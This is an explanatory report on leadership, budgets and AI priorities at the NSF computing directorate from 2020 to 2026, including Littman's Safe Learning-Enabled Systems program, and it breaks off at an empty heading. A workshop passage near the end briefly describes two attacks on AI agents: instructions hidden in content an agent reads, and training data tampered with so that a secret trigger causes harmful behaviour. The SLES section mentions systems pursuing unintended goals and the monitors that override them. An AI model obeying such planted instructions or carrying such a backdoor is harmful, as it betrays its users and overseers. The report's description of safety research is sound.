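# Leadership and AI priorities at the US National Science Foundation's computing directorate: Martonosi, Hager and Littman

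## The NSF computing directorate: posts, powers and leaders since 2020

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds basic research across the sciences and engineering. Congress founded it in 1950, and most of its money goes to universities as grants. One of its eight directorates, the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), funds most federally supported academic computer science, including AI research. Margaret Martonosi, a specialist in computer architecture at Princeton, led CISE from February 2020 to December 2023. Greg Hager, who works on robotics and computer vision at Johns Hopkins, led it from June 2024 to May 2025, and Michael Littman of Brown University ran its AI division from 2022 to 2025. Within limits that others set, all three helped decide how much public money went to AI research and to research on AI's risks.

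For most of these years CISE had four units, which Da Silva and Qidwai (2024) listed for the National Academies in *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) Directorate Overview*. The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure pays for supercomputers, research software and networks. Computing and Communication Foundations covered algorithms and the theory behind hardware and software, while Computer and Network Systems covered networking, computer systems and some education. The Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) was the main division for AI. Its three core programs were Human-Centered Computing, Information Integration and Informatics (mostly data and databases), and Robust Intelligence, where researchers in machine learning, vision, language and robotics usually applied. An assistant director headed the directorate and reported to the NSF director. Each division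 had its own director, who oversaw its programs and signed off on its grants.

In *Margaret Martonosi on the National Science Foundation*, a Princeton Engineering interview from after her return to campus, Martonosi put CISE's budget at $1 billion and its staff at about 150, and likened the job to a dean's. She also said that NSF provides 80 percent of federal funding for academic computer science. *The Computing & Information Science & Engineering Landscape* (Martonosi, 2020), a slide deck from her first year in the post, put the share above 85 percent. Neither figure includes company spending, which in AI is now many times larger.

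The same slides show that in fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), CISE had a budget of $981 million, received 8,616 proposals and made 2,009 awards. Those counts give a funding rate of 23 percent; the 21 percent success rate shown on the slide covers research grants only. By fiscal year 2023, according to Da Silva and Qidwai, the budget had reached $1,035.9 million and the funding rate 29 percent, with 1,847 awards from 6,401 proposals. The rate rose because the number of proposals fell more sharply than the number of awards.

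### From a White House priority to a grant

The direction on AI comes from the White House and Congress. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), for example, ties the agency's AI spending to an executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. An assistant director does not set this direction. Martonosi described the job at this stage as having ideas ready, so that if Congress or the White House told NSF to spend more on, say, the environment, CISE would already know how. This preparation matters because an instruction to spend more on AI could mean chips, tutoring software or safety guarantees, and whoever has a worked-out plan is well placed to settle which.

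Directorate leaders then argue for their budget request inside NSF, partly by describing what the country would forgo at a lower figure, and the White House decides the amount that goes to Congress. Computing can gain even when NSF as a whole is cut, as in the president's request for fiscal year 2021, which proposed 6.5 percent less for NSF and 5 percent more for CISE. Congress decides the final total but need not set a directorate's share. The 2027 appropriation text in the White House's *National Science Foundation* (2026), the agency's chapter of the federal budget, has a single sum of $3.41 billion for research, with a minimum for Antarctic logistics and no line for computing.

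Once NSF has money, its staff publish solicitations, which are calls for proposals that set the subject, the rules and the sum available. CISE leaders have the most discretion at this stage. For example, CISE leads the National AI Research Institutes program, which funds multi-university centers at about $20 million each over five years, and chooses the themes for each round. Trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people have good reason to rely on, was among the themes of the first round in 2020. In the round that was open when Martonosi left, NSF sought institutes on astronomy, materials research and new methods for strengthening AI, according to its *A Message from CISE Leadership*. Other directorates share the cost, as the geosciences directorate did for an institute on weather and climate, so a CISE leader needs partners, and the call includes the partners' subjects.

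Much of the money is awarded through broader calls in which researchers propose their own topics. *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, NJIT's notice of one such call, lists a budget of $280 million for programs ranging from algorithms to computer systems. Leaders have less influence over which questions get studied through these calls than through a dedicated solicitation.

Program officers, who are experts in the field, then collect advisory reviews from outside scientists. CISE held 389 review panels in fiscal year 2019. Mervis (2025) described the system in *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions*. The program officer picks the strongest proposals and asks the division director to concur, which is the final step for all but the biggest grants. (At the National Institutes of Health, advisory councils have the final say and rely on the ratings of outside experts.)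 A division director could therefore turn down a grant that the reviewers and the program officer both liked. The assistant director is not ordinarily involved, though a $20 million institute presumably counts among the biggest grants and needs approval above the division director. Martonosi and Hager could ensure that there was money for some kind of AI research, but Littman was much more directly involved in choosing who received it.

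### Officeholders and the rotator system

Martonosi's appointment took effect on 1 February 2020, according to Brody's *Margaret Martonosi Named Head of NSF Computer, Information Science Directorate*. Hager's took effect on 3 June 2024, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Names Gregory Hager as CISE Directorate Head*. CISE's newsletters date most of the other handovers to within a few months.

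| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant director, CISE | Margaret Martonosi | February 2020 to December 2023 |
| Acting assistant director, CISE | Dilma Da Silva | December 2023 to June 2024 |
| Assistant director, CISE | Greg Hager | June 2024 to May 2025 |
| Acting assistant director, CISE | Ellen Zegura | mid-2025 to early 2026 |
| Directorate head, CISE | Irina Dolinskaya | in post by January 2026; latest dated listing May 2026 |
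| Division director, IIS | Michael Littman | 2022 to mid-2025 |
| Acting division director, IIS | Wendy Nilsen | from mid-2025; division gone by January 2026 |

Dolinskaya's title is new. In May 2026, *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* (Zhang, 2026) listed Dolinskaya as head of CISE, with no assistant director. By then, Zegura had moved to the NSF director's office to work on AI across the agency. As of December 2026, IIS has no head because NSF has dissolved it.

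Many of NSF's leaders have been rotators, researchers who work at the agency for a few years and then return to a university or other employer. Martonosi counted herself as one. Rotators held six of the eight assistant director posts and 18 of the 36 division director posts in October 2024, according to a report by NSF's inspector general that Zhang cites.

The system brings in people with firsthand knowledge of their field, but it reduces continuity. The White House issued its research priorities for fiscal year 2027 in September 2025, NSF sent its request to Congress in April 2026, and the fiscal year began in October 2026. Such a cycle takes over a year, longer than Hager's whole term. Even Martonosi's term of almost four years was too short to cover the first seven AI institutes from planning to completion. NSF announced them on 26 August 2020, less than seven months after she arrived,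 so much of the planning must have come before her, and their five-year awards outlasted her time at the agency.

Deputies provided most of what continuity there was. Nilsen had been deputy director of IIS since 2021, before Littman came, and took over when Littman left. A deputy can keep programs running but won't necessarily spend scarce money on a departed leader's favorite idea.

### What happened at NSF in 2025 and 2026

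In April 2025 NSF terminated more than 400 grants that it deemed related to diversity, equity and inclusion or to combating misinformation. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned a week later, 16 months before the end of his six-year term (Zhang 2025, *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*). By 8 May Mervis put the total at almost 1,400 grants terminated in three weeks, worth more than $1 billion. A crowdsourced list of the first cuts placed CISE's Computer and Network Systems among the five hardest-hit divisions. NSF also abolished its directorates' advisory committees, the panels of outside scientists that let researchers talk to their funders. Martonosi had sat on CISE's committee before leading the directorate, and the committee was still adding members in December 2023.

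Some of the more drastic plans of that spring did not happen, or happened only in part. The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by about 55 percent for fiscal year 2026, but Congress refused. President Trump signed the funding act on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). That is about 3 percent less than in 2024. CISE kept nearly all of its funding, with $945 million for 2025 and an estimated $1,004 million for 2026 in the White House's budget tables.

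The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, had asked for a plan to lay off half of NSF's staff, a larger cut than the one that followed. *Challenges await NSF's next director* (McKenzie and Zhang, 2026) reports that NSF went from about 1,700 employees in May 2025 to around 1,300 the following February, when its chief management officer called the level "too low" and said the agency was seeking approval to hire.

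NSF told staff on 8 May 2025 that it was abolishing all 37 of its divisions, but they took longer to disappear than the first news suggested. A CISE newsletter that summer still announced an acting director for IIS. The agency made its reorganization public on 15 December 2025, and in January NSF (2026) told computer scientists that CISE now had six thematic sections. The old IIS subjects are spread across these sections, so no single official now oversees as broad a range of AI research as Littman did. Human-centered computing shares a section with education. NSF's *Computing and AI Foundations* describes a section that covers machine learning, computer vision, language technologies and databases, along with algorithms and communications from other former divisions. The Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems section covers research on making intelligent systems operate safely and reliably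 in physical settings.

Rotators lost their power to supervise. Federal guidance from 2022 already barred non-federal employees from managing federal employees, but the inspector general reported in August 2025 that NSF had kept appointing them to such posts. The agency has since made career staff the heads of its directorates. *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026), from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), reports that these heads make hiring and grant decisions, while the remaining assistant directors advise. NSF, however, told Zhang that assistant directors still "provide leadership" through their expertise. This difference has no practical effect at CISE while it has no assistant director. An internal memo also set a target of cutting the number of rotators from nearly 400 to about 70. McKenzie and Zhang confirm a major reduction by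 spring 2026, but the current number may differ from the target.

NSF is also changing how it awards grants. Since January 2026, program officers have had more freedom to decide how many reviews a proposal needs. In a letter of 10 September, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), acting director Brian Stone promised fewer and simpler funding calls. Some would be open to researchers' own ideas, while others would have a goal set by NSF, which would "specify the objective, never the method". Stone also announced trials of "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the panel might otherwise reject. If the trials spread, individual reviewers' judgment will carry more weight relative to consensus.

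Hardly anyone above CISE has a settled position. In April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF (CBS News, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*). The White House formally nominated Jim O'Neill, a former health official and investor, as director in March, but the Senate had not confirmed O'Neill by 21 October. That day Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* that Stone would leave at the end of the year.

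### The 2027 budget

The White House has again asked for deep cuts to NSF. Its request for fiscal year 2027 would give the agency $3.96 billion, 55 percent less than in 2026, and would cut CISE by about two-thirds, from an estimated $1,004 million to $346 million. AI remains one of the request's priorities, with $655 million across the agency. Even if CISE spent its entire budget on AI, $309 million of that would have to come from elsewhere in NSF. CISE has been the agency's main funder of AI, accounting for $323 million of a total of somewhat more than $500 million in fiscal year 2020.

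Congress has so far shown little support for this. On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion for NSF by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The research account, which funds CISE, would fall by $736 million to $6.44 billion, according to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*. The effective cut would be larger, since the bill also moves science education into the same account. The Senate had not yet acted two weeks later, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, was still advising appropriators in September on what to do in December.

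## Martonosi and Hager on AI priorities and trust

Martonosi and Hager both wanted CISE to support a lot of AI research, and both said that AI should be trustworthy. Martonosi led CISE for almost four years, during which NSF and its partners set up 25 AI research institutes. Hager led it for only eleven months. He announced a security and trust program, but work on it had begun in 2022, under Martonosi.

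### Martonosi's three "inflection points"

Martonosi described CISE's priorities before a campus visit in September 2022, in the Boston University interview *How the National Science Foundation Is Advancing Computer and Information Science Research*. She said computing had reached three "inflection points", which were shaping NSF's investments.

The first was the end of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades this made chips faster and cheaper, but fitting more transistors onto a chip at a reasonable cost is getting harder. Larger AI models need more computation, and researchers can no longer count on cheaper chips to supply it.

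Martonosi called the second "AI for everyone". AI now affected the economy, national security and the rest of science, so it was no longer a side topic within computer science. NSF had to work out how to fund a field that broad and how to draw on more of the country's talent.

The third was the design of beneficial sociotechnical systems, which include both technology and the people and institutions that use it. Computing had become so much a part of daily life that people could hardly opt out, so Martonosi concluded that researchers should ask "should I do this?" as well as whether they can. She wanted society to have the benefits of computing, with "guardrails" to limit the harms.

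Martonosi did not say who should answer the "should" question, or what should happen when the answer is no. For another of her priorities, broadening participation in computing, CISE required a plan from anyone who asked for more than $600,000. She estimated that the field was drawing on only about 30 percent of the US population. She mentioned no comparable requirement for the "should" question, but two investments in 2023 funded work on it: an institute on trustworthy AI and the AI safety program in Littman's division. In *NSF Letter to CISE Community* that summer, Martonosi also invited computer scientists to comment on a planned national AI strategy, which was to cover AI's effects on government and society as well as research.

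### The AI Institutes

Looking back on the job in 2024, Martonosi gave the National AI Research Institutes as her main example of AI funding. She told Princeton Engineering that the program grew from no institutes to 25 during her term, with about a dozen universities in each. At $20 million each over five years, 25 institutes cost $500 million, or $100 million a year while all of them are running. That is about a tenth of CISE's 2023 budget, although CISE did not fund the whole program. If a dozen universities split an institute's $4 million a year evenly, each gets only about $330,000, enough for a few doctoral students and some of a professor's time.

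In the Boston University interview, Martonosi traced NSF's practice of sharing such costs among its directorates to ten "big ideas" that the agency had launched about six years earlier. These research challenges belonged to no single directorate, so NSF had to develop ways to manage money across several directorates.

In May 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven institutes, again $20 million each. NSF put the total for the whole network, including money from outside partners, at "close to half a billion dollars", in line with the sum above.

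| Institute | Lead university | Subject | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Maryland | Trustworthy AI in law and society | NSF, National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| ACTION | California, Santa Barbara | AI agents that defend computer networks | NSF, Department of Homeland Security, IBM |
| AI-CLIMATE | Minnesota | Farming and forestry under climate change | Department of Agriculture |
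| ARNI | Columbia | Links between AI and the brain | NSF, Department of Defense |
| AI-SDM | Carnegie Mellon | Decisions in disasters and public health | No specific partner |
| INVITE | Illinois | AI tools that help children persist and collaborate | NSF, Department of Education |
| AI4ExceptionalEd | Buffalo | Speech and language screening for children | NSF, Department of Education |

NSF named only the Department of Agriculture as the funder of AI-CLIMATE, so some of the half billion was not NSF's money at all.

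TRAILS is the only institute in the table whose main subject is trust. Its researchers study what trust in AI looks like, whether people can trust current technical solutions, and which policies could keep AI trustworthy. They also involve the public in designing AI systems, especially communities that developers have tended to ignore. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps fund TRAILS, said at the time that the ability to measure an AI system's trustworthiness was "limited".

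NSF said that all seven institutes would promote "ethical and trustworthy" AI, and some of the others overlap with the subject. The Carnegie Mellon team, for instance, wants to help emergency managers make robust and trustworthy decisions with AI. But ACTION is mainly about using AI for security rather than making AI itself secure.

Martonosi compared computing to a Swiss Army knife because its tools are useful in many other fields, and she worried that people would not notice how much it contributed to them. Her argument for funding so much applied work was that visible work on problems such as climate change would help the public appreciate computing and attract students who care more about solving a problem than about a particular technique.

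### Data and computing power for universities

Boston University also asked Martonosi how CISE could stop early- and mid-career researchers from leaving for industry. She said one of her main concerns was infrastructure. With the right data and computing power, she argued, academics could compete on more equal terms with companies, and researchers at less well-equipped universities could compete with those at better-equipped ones. NSF was already paying for specialized computers and discounted access to commercial cloud services. She thought data was the harder problem. She hoped scientists would be able to combine data from any of NSF's telescopes, environmental sites and research ships to look for discoveries.

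Computing power also matters for trust, because a university group that cannot run large models has little chance of checking what companies say about them. But a lack of computing power can explain only part of the move to industry. Martonosi told Princeton Engineering that many American students graduate with large loans and can immediately earn the highest salary their family has ever seen. CISE responded with a separate program, CSGrad4US, which gives people already working in industry a year of mentoring and then three years of funding for a doctorate.

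Shared infrastructure, which Martonosi argued for, has lasted better than most priorities from that period. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and AI models, was running as a pilot when Hager arrived. By spring 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF. These figures measure how widely NSF has spread access but not how much computing each team received, which determines whether academics are keeping up with industry. NSF is now establishing an operations center to coordinate the companies and agencies that provide the resources.

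### Hager's earlier reports on AI

Hager's best-known research, on the "language of surgery", uses video and motion data to analyze how surgeons operate. NSF credited him with 39 patents and with helping found four companies. From 2014 to 2016 he chaired the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which brings computer scientists together to propose research directions. During those years he also helped write two reports on AI's effects on society.

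One was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The study, known as AI100 and based at Stanford University, appoints a new panel about every five years. Hager was one of 17 members of the first panel, and Littman chaired the second, which reported in 2021. Hager's panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. AI in 2016 consisted of specialized systems, and each new application typically took years of research.

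In the overview the panel went much further, writing that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The state of the technology in 2016 was good evidence that no threat was imminent, but little evidence of what might ever be possible, and the panel supported the remark only with a contrast to the movies.

The point about specialized systems is now out of date, because a single language model can write software, tutor students and prove theorems without years of separate work to build a system for each task. That weakens the panel's reassurance but does not refute it, because a system can be general without having lasting goals of its own.

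The panel thought AI would cause problems, mainly for jobs, privacy and fairness. This focus partly reflects its assignment, which was to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses. The panel wanted AI's benefits to be "broadly shared across society". It asked for more resources for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and for the removal of obstacles to that research. It also argued that if society treated AI mainly with fear and suspicion, development would slow or go underground, which would hinder work on safety and reliability.

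Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the people behind the report meant it to start conversations about how to shape and share AI. Barbara Grosz had chaired the committee that oversaw the study, and Peter Stone had chaired the study panel. Hager was willing to sign the report, but because it had so many authors, readers can't tell from it which parts mattered most to him.

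Hager was the first of eleven authors on the other report, which came out of a workshop his consortium held with the White House science office in June 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017) accepted that it was legitimate to study the ethical, legal and safety problems of future AI, but they didn't want those problems to distract from what AI could soon do for people. One of their examples was a system in Pittsburgh that adjusts traffic lights to approaching cars. Its first deployment cut travel times by 25 percent and waiting times by over 40 percent. In the same chapter, they called for lower standards for testing new AI technologies and transportation models, apparently so that cities could try them sooner.

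They were more demanding at the end of the report, where they wanted AI models to be interpretable and transparent because a "black box" might base its conclusions on racist or sexist inferences from biased data. They wrote that a person with better knowledge or control than the AI system must be in charge. They also considered it a matter of justice that AI's benefits reach every part of society. Hager returned to both trust and the fair distribution of AI's benefits when he was at NSF.

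### Hager's newsletters and resignation

In the December newsletter from NSF (2024), Hager wrote about a new National Academies report on AI and the future of work. He asked how AI's benefits could be "distributed equitably" and how researchers could create trustworthy AI systems. He suggested that computer scientists could make AI more transparent and accountable, study its effects on the labor market, and design educational tools for the next generation. He also announced Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, the successor to CISE's main cybersecurity program. The new program funds research on people and their social setting as well as on computer systems and data.

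Hager opened the April 2025 newsletter from NSF by describing an agency in transition "as it aligns with the priorities of the new Administration". He wrote that AI and quantum technologies "remain key priorities" and that much of CISE's work fitted the vision of the new White House science director. He described AI as part of nearly every area of computing and linked it to "national prosperity". He did not mention trustworthy AI or sharing AI's benefits equitably in the letter, although he did hope for innovations that "benefit the American people".

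Hager did not explain the difference, and it is weak evidence of a change in his views. In December he had two reasons to mention trust, a program with the word in its title and a report on AI's social effects, whereas in April he was writing about upheaval at the agency. Trust was also not a regular topic in these letters. Hager did not mention it in his first newsletter, which NSF sent out in 2024 under the previous administration. Martonosi did not mention it in NSF's *A Fond Farewell* either, though she named AI, semiconductors and advanced wireless as crucial to the nation's future.

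Hager left on 9 May 2025, the day after NSF told staff it was abolishing its divisions. In *Farewell Message*, Hager (2025) said he was returning to Johns Hopkins but gave no reason for leaving. He said serving the computing community had been an honor, acknowledged "significant changes" and the uncertainty they brought, and asked colleagues to keep making the case for computing research.

Hager was more open in a letter he sent through the Computing Research Association, which represents computer science departments and research laboratories. *A Bittersweet Anniversary* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quoted from the letter after listing that spring's cuts and departures at NSF. Hager wrote about what "these circumstances" meant for "my ability to carry out my vision", to speak for computing research and to lead authentically. His words suggest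 that he left because he felt he could no longer do the job properly, and they do not point to a dispute over AI.

### Zegura's agenda for AI

Ellen Zegura, who had run CISE's networking and systems division, took over as acting head. In early 2026 she described her plans in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wanted NSF to remove obstacles to AI adoption, especially the cost of computing and the shortage of AI chips. NSF would also support the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department-led effort to build a national AI platform, and look for needs the mission did not cover, such as training workers.

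Zegura expected NSF to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing. She thought it could still give many researchers access to the next level down, where she saw more room for new and disruptive ideas. But those researchers had to stay "in shooting distance" of the top, or they would have no way to take an idea from a first test to full scale. This aim is more modest than Martonosi's hope of leveling the playing field with industry, but it too will cost more if companies keep increasing their spending.

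NSF is also funding open models. According to NSF, it is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million to an Allen Institute for AI project to build fully open models for scientific research. NSF's share is almost the cost of four AI institutes. Open models should let academics examine and modify the models themselves, which they usually can't do when they pay for access to a company's model.

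Zegura called the AI institutes "extremely successful" and was inclined to continue them. In 2025 NSF had announced another $100 million, with Capital One and Intel as partners, for five institutes and a central hub. The institutes' subjects include mental health, materials and drug development. She admitted that the partnerships were difficult because partners commit for years, during which their staff and the technology change. NSF was reworking how it sets up the partnerships.

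Another program, AI-Ready America, is devoted entirely to adoption and supports coordination hubs in the states and territories. NSF plans to pay a national coordinator up to $5 million a year for up to five years. Across the agency, AI spending exceeds $700 million a year, according to NSF's page *Super Intelligence*. The title uses that term because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to use it. NSF applies the term to work going back to the early 1960s, so here it means AI in general, not a system far more capable than people.

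Of Zegura's projects, the test beds come closest to the earlier concern with trust. They are real settings, such as farms and transportation systems, where researchers can try out AI. Zegura told the CISE community that they would allow safe evaluation and help to make AI reliable. NSF put more emphasis on prototyping new systems and bringing them to market, as the White House's AI Action Plan had asked. The same trial can serve both purposes, since engineers can find a system's faults while farmers see whether it works. NSF has so far awarded a little over $2 million for the test beds, all of it for planning.

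## Littman's NSF program for safe and reliable AI

Michael Littman took over IIS in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had worked since the late 1980s on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions. He oversaw $200 million a year for AI-related research at NSF, according to Brown University (2025). Some of that money went to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), a program that NSF opened in 2023 with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program sought ways to guarantee that machine learning systems are safe.

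### Why learned systems are hard to fix

For decades, many AI researchers wrote a system's knowledge and rules by hand. If such a system makes a mistake, a programmer can look for the faulty rule and change it. A machine learning system learns from data instead, so it can do things nobody knows how to program, but it has no such rule to change. In FedScoop's *Director of NSF's AI division discusses the tech's limits and opportunities*, Littman used this difference to explain why chatbots kept giving strange answers. He said there was "no obvious way to intervene to fix it". Developers can train a chatbot further, but this adjusts a vast number of internal values at once and can spoil behavior that was fine before.

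Littman wanted to combine the strengths of the two approaches. He said many researchers hoped to use language models to let people say what they wanted. A program with explicit rules could then do the rest of the work. People could inspect and correct those rules, although the language model might still misunderstand the request.

This was also why NSF kept funding research on knowledge-based and logic-based AI when language models were getting most of the attention. Littman told FedScoop that the eventual answer would involve "a combination of these ideas". He did not say how NSF divided the money. Companies were already spending heavily on language models, so it made sense for a public agency to fund the alternatives even if it wasn't sure they would be needed.

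Mathematics has since given Littman's argument some support. In *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), he described how an AI system can write a proof, have a program check it, and learn from the result. The checker works by logic alone, so this is the kind of combination he wanted. It depends on mathematics having an exact standard of correctness, which most tasks lack. Littman also acknowledged how much neural networks and large amounts of computation had achieved in reinforcement learning without such help. He said the old problems were now "more solved in a practical sense" but no better understood.

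### What NSF asked researchers to show

NSF published its solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in February 2023. It planned to spend $20 million, half in each of two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The funders could observe the review process, but NSF chose the projects. At $10 million a year, the program's budget was equivalent to 5 percent of the money Littman oversaw. Two other CISE divisions helped run the program.

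Applicants had to address "end-to-end" safety, meaning the safety of the whole system and not only the part that learns. A self-driving car, for example, has a network that recognizes pedestrians, software that decides what to do, and ordinary brakes. Even if the network recognizes 99 percent of the pedestrians in a set of photographs, the car may not stop in time.

Each team therefore had to state in plain English what safety meant for its system, precisely enough for someone to prove or test it, and explain why it mattered. For the car, the standard might be that it never hits a pedestrian who has been visible for three seconds. The team also had to name the conditions the guarantee depended on, such as a dry road, and offer a method for establishing how far the system met the standard. It then had to test the method with rigorous simulation, prototypes and work on actual systems. NSF would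 return without review any proposal for more than $800,000 that lacked an experiment on an actual system.

NSF asked for safety guarantees in realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions, because it accepted that checking a learned component against every possible input might be impossible. It also wanted better ways to monitor systems in use, since designers can't foresee every danger.

The failures that concerned NSF included "competently achieving unintended objectives". This is a central worry about advanced AI, because a more capable system can do more damage if it has the wrong goal. But NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which seems to rule out work on users who trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. It also excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

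Littman told Federal News Network that he had a harder goal, software that "remains safe even as it continues to adapt to the data that it's given". Engineers might prove that a drone's controller will keep it away from walls, but if the drone keeps learning from its flights, the controller changes and the proof may no longer hold. The engineers then have to limit what the drone can learn, check every update, or add a safeguard that works whatever it learns. The solicitation required researchers to allow for changing conditions, but a system that stopped learning once it was in use could still qualify.

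### Biased data

A system that keeps learning needs good data as well as more of it. Littman's example, as Federal News Network paraphrased it, compared training a facial recognition system on 120 faces with an even spread of skin tones and training it on 10,000 white faces. The smaller set gives much better results, according to the article. A system trained only on white faces can do well in training by learning what distinguishes white people from one another, and the training doesn't penalize it for confusing people with darker skin. Littman called such systems "lazy" because they take the shortcuts that limited data allows.

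Littman's comparison is an illustration, and he did not describe training the two systems. Their results would depend on whom they had to recognize. The system trained on 10,000 white faces would probably be better at recognizing white people, and 120 faces may be too few to train any useful system. Still, the example helps explain why NSF would not settle for a good score on a fixed set of test cases. If the test faces are all white too, the score will be high and nobody will notice that the system recognizes other people poorly.

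### The first 11 projects

NSF had chosen the first projects by December 2023, when Mallon (2023) wrote about the University of Pennsylvania's share in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. NSF funded 11 projects, two more than planned, with an average of just under $1 million each, according to *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

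Harvard's project was about generative AI such as ChatGPT. The researchers planned to develop ways of deploying AI with mathematical guarantees that it would behave as intended, along with lasting checks and fail-safes. They included both "near and long term" safety in the title, which makes the project the closest match to Open Philanthropy's interest in advanced AI. Their goal was also especially hard, because a mathematical guarantee needs an exact definition of the intended behavior, and nobody has one for a chatbot that will discuss almost anything.

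Researchers at Princeton proposed a supervisor that would monitor a robot or self-driving car and intervene when necessary. They called it "maximally-symbolic", which suggests they wanted it to use explicit concepts and rules wherever possible. Naira Hovakimyan's team at the University of Illinois and a partner at the University of South Carolina worked on a version of Simplex, an established design in which a more dependable controller takes over from a high-performance one when the system is at risk.

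Littman asked where to intervene, and in both designs engineers do so outside the learned component. They don't have to repair that component if they can override it. This works best when they can define danger in physical terms, such as the distance to a wall. It is much harder with a chatbot, because its harmful answers can look a lot like its useful ones.

Judging by NSF's summaries, eight of the 11 projects were mainly about robots, vehicles, power grids and other systems that act on their surroundings. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for instance, planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations, find where it failed, and improve it so that it did not fail the same way again. Only two projects, Harvard's and one at UCLA and Illinois, dealt mainly with AI that generates content. The remaining project, at Wisconsin, was about detecting data unlike anything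 a system was trained on. The solicitation may have contributed to this pattern, since it is easier to write a precise safety standard for a drone than for a conversation.

SLES is good evidence that Littman cared about making learned systems reliable. He promoted it in interviews, and *Artificial Intelligence* (DeBlanc-Knowles and Littman, 2024), a slide presentation to the National Science Board, listed it first among programs on AI's risks and effects. The program is much weaker evidence that he shared Open Philanthropy's concern about advanced AI, because someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still want self-driving cars to be safe. In addition, program officers from three divisions ran the competition, and the projects depended on who applied.

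### The second round and the 2025 workshop

The second-round grants that universities and researchers have described began between August and October 2024. Tianyi Zhang at Purdue is working on ways to find and repair faults in self-driving software when vehicles come close to colliding, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis at Georgia Tech received $400,000, according to the university's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The project's summary on CPS-VO, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, describes a plan to combine learning that uses a model of how the surroundings behave with learning that does not.

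The largest of these grants was for robots that help older people keep living at home. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* gives the amount as $1,499,417, almost the maximum. Progress may be slow. Littman told Scallan in October 2026 that AI was still "very far behind" on robots that can navigate a house. He said that collecting experience with physical robots takes too long and that there are too many special cases.

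All three projects continue the first round's emphasis on machines that act in the physical world. They are only part of their round, for which NSF had planned about nine awards.

NSF planned only two rounds of SLES and has since archived it, so the archiving does not imply a cancellation. NSF's program page does not list a successor, although one of CISE's new sections covers the safety of intelligent systems in physical settings. Research under the existing grants should continue for some time. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, for example, gives September 2027 as the end date for a first-round project.

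Littman attended a meeting of SLES researchers at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. Most of the researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, which use mathematics to check how a system can behave. The organizers also invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to extend the subject to chatbots and medical advice. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes what the group thought researchers could and could not guarantee.

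| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A guarantee that covers the worst case | Hard to apply to large systems |
| Probabilistic verification | A guarantee that holds with a stated probability | Can miss rare events, and fails if conditions change |
| Monitoring during use | Detection of unsafe behavior as it happens | The monitor often has no correct answer to compare with |
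| Testing and simulation | Practical evidence of faults | No guarantee |

None of these methods yet provides the strong assurance that SLES sought for language models. The participants said it was difficult in practice to put strong mathematical limits on what such a model would do. They recommended, among other approaches, combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning so that people could explain and verify the results. That is close to what Littman had told FedScoop, but it was still a proposal for research.

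The group also considered attacks on AI systems, which the SLES solicitation had excluded. It was particularly concerned about AI agents that use other software. An attacker might hide instructions in what an agent reads, or tamper with its training data so that a secret signal triggers harmful behavior.

The workshop report's final argument for public funding is that companies give safety less priority because they find it hard to make money from it, so government agencies should pay academics to work on it. This is plausible for general theory that any competitor could use, but less convincing for everyday reliability, which customers will pay for. Many of the participants also depended on such grants, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

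### The 2023 national research plan

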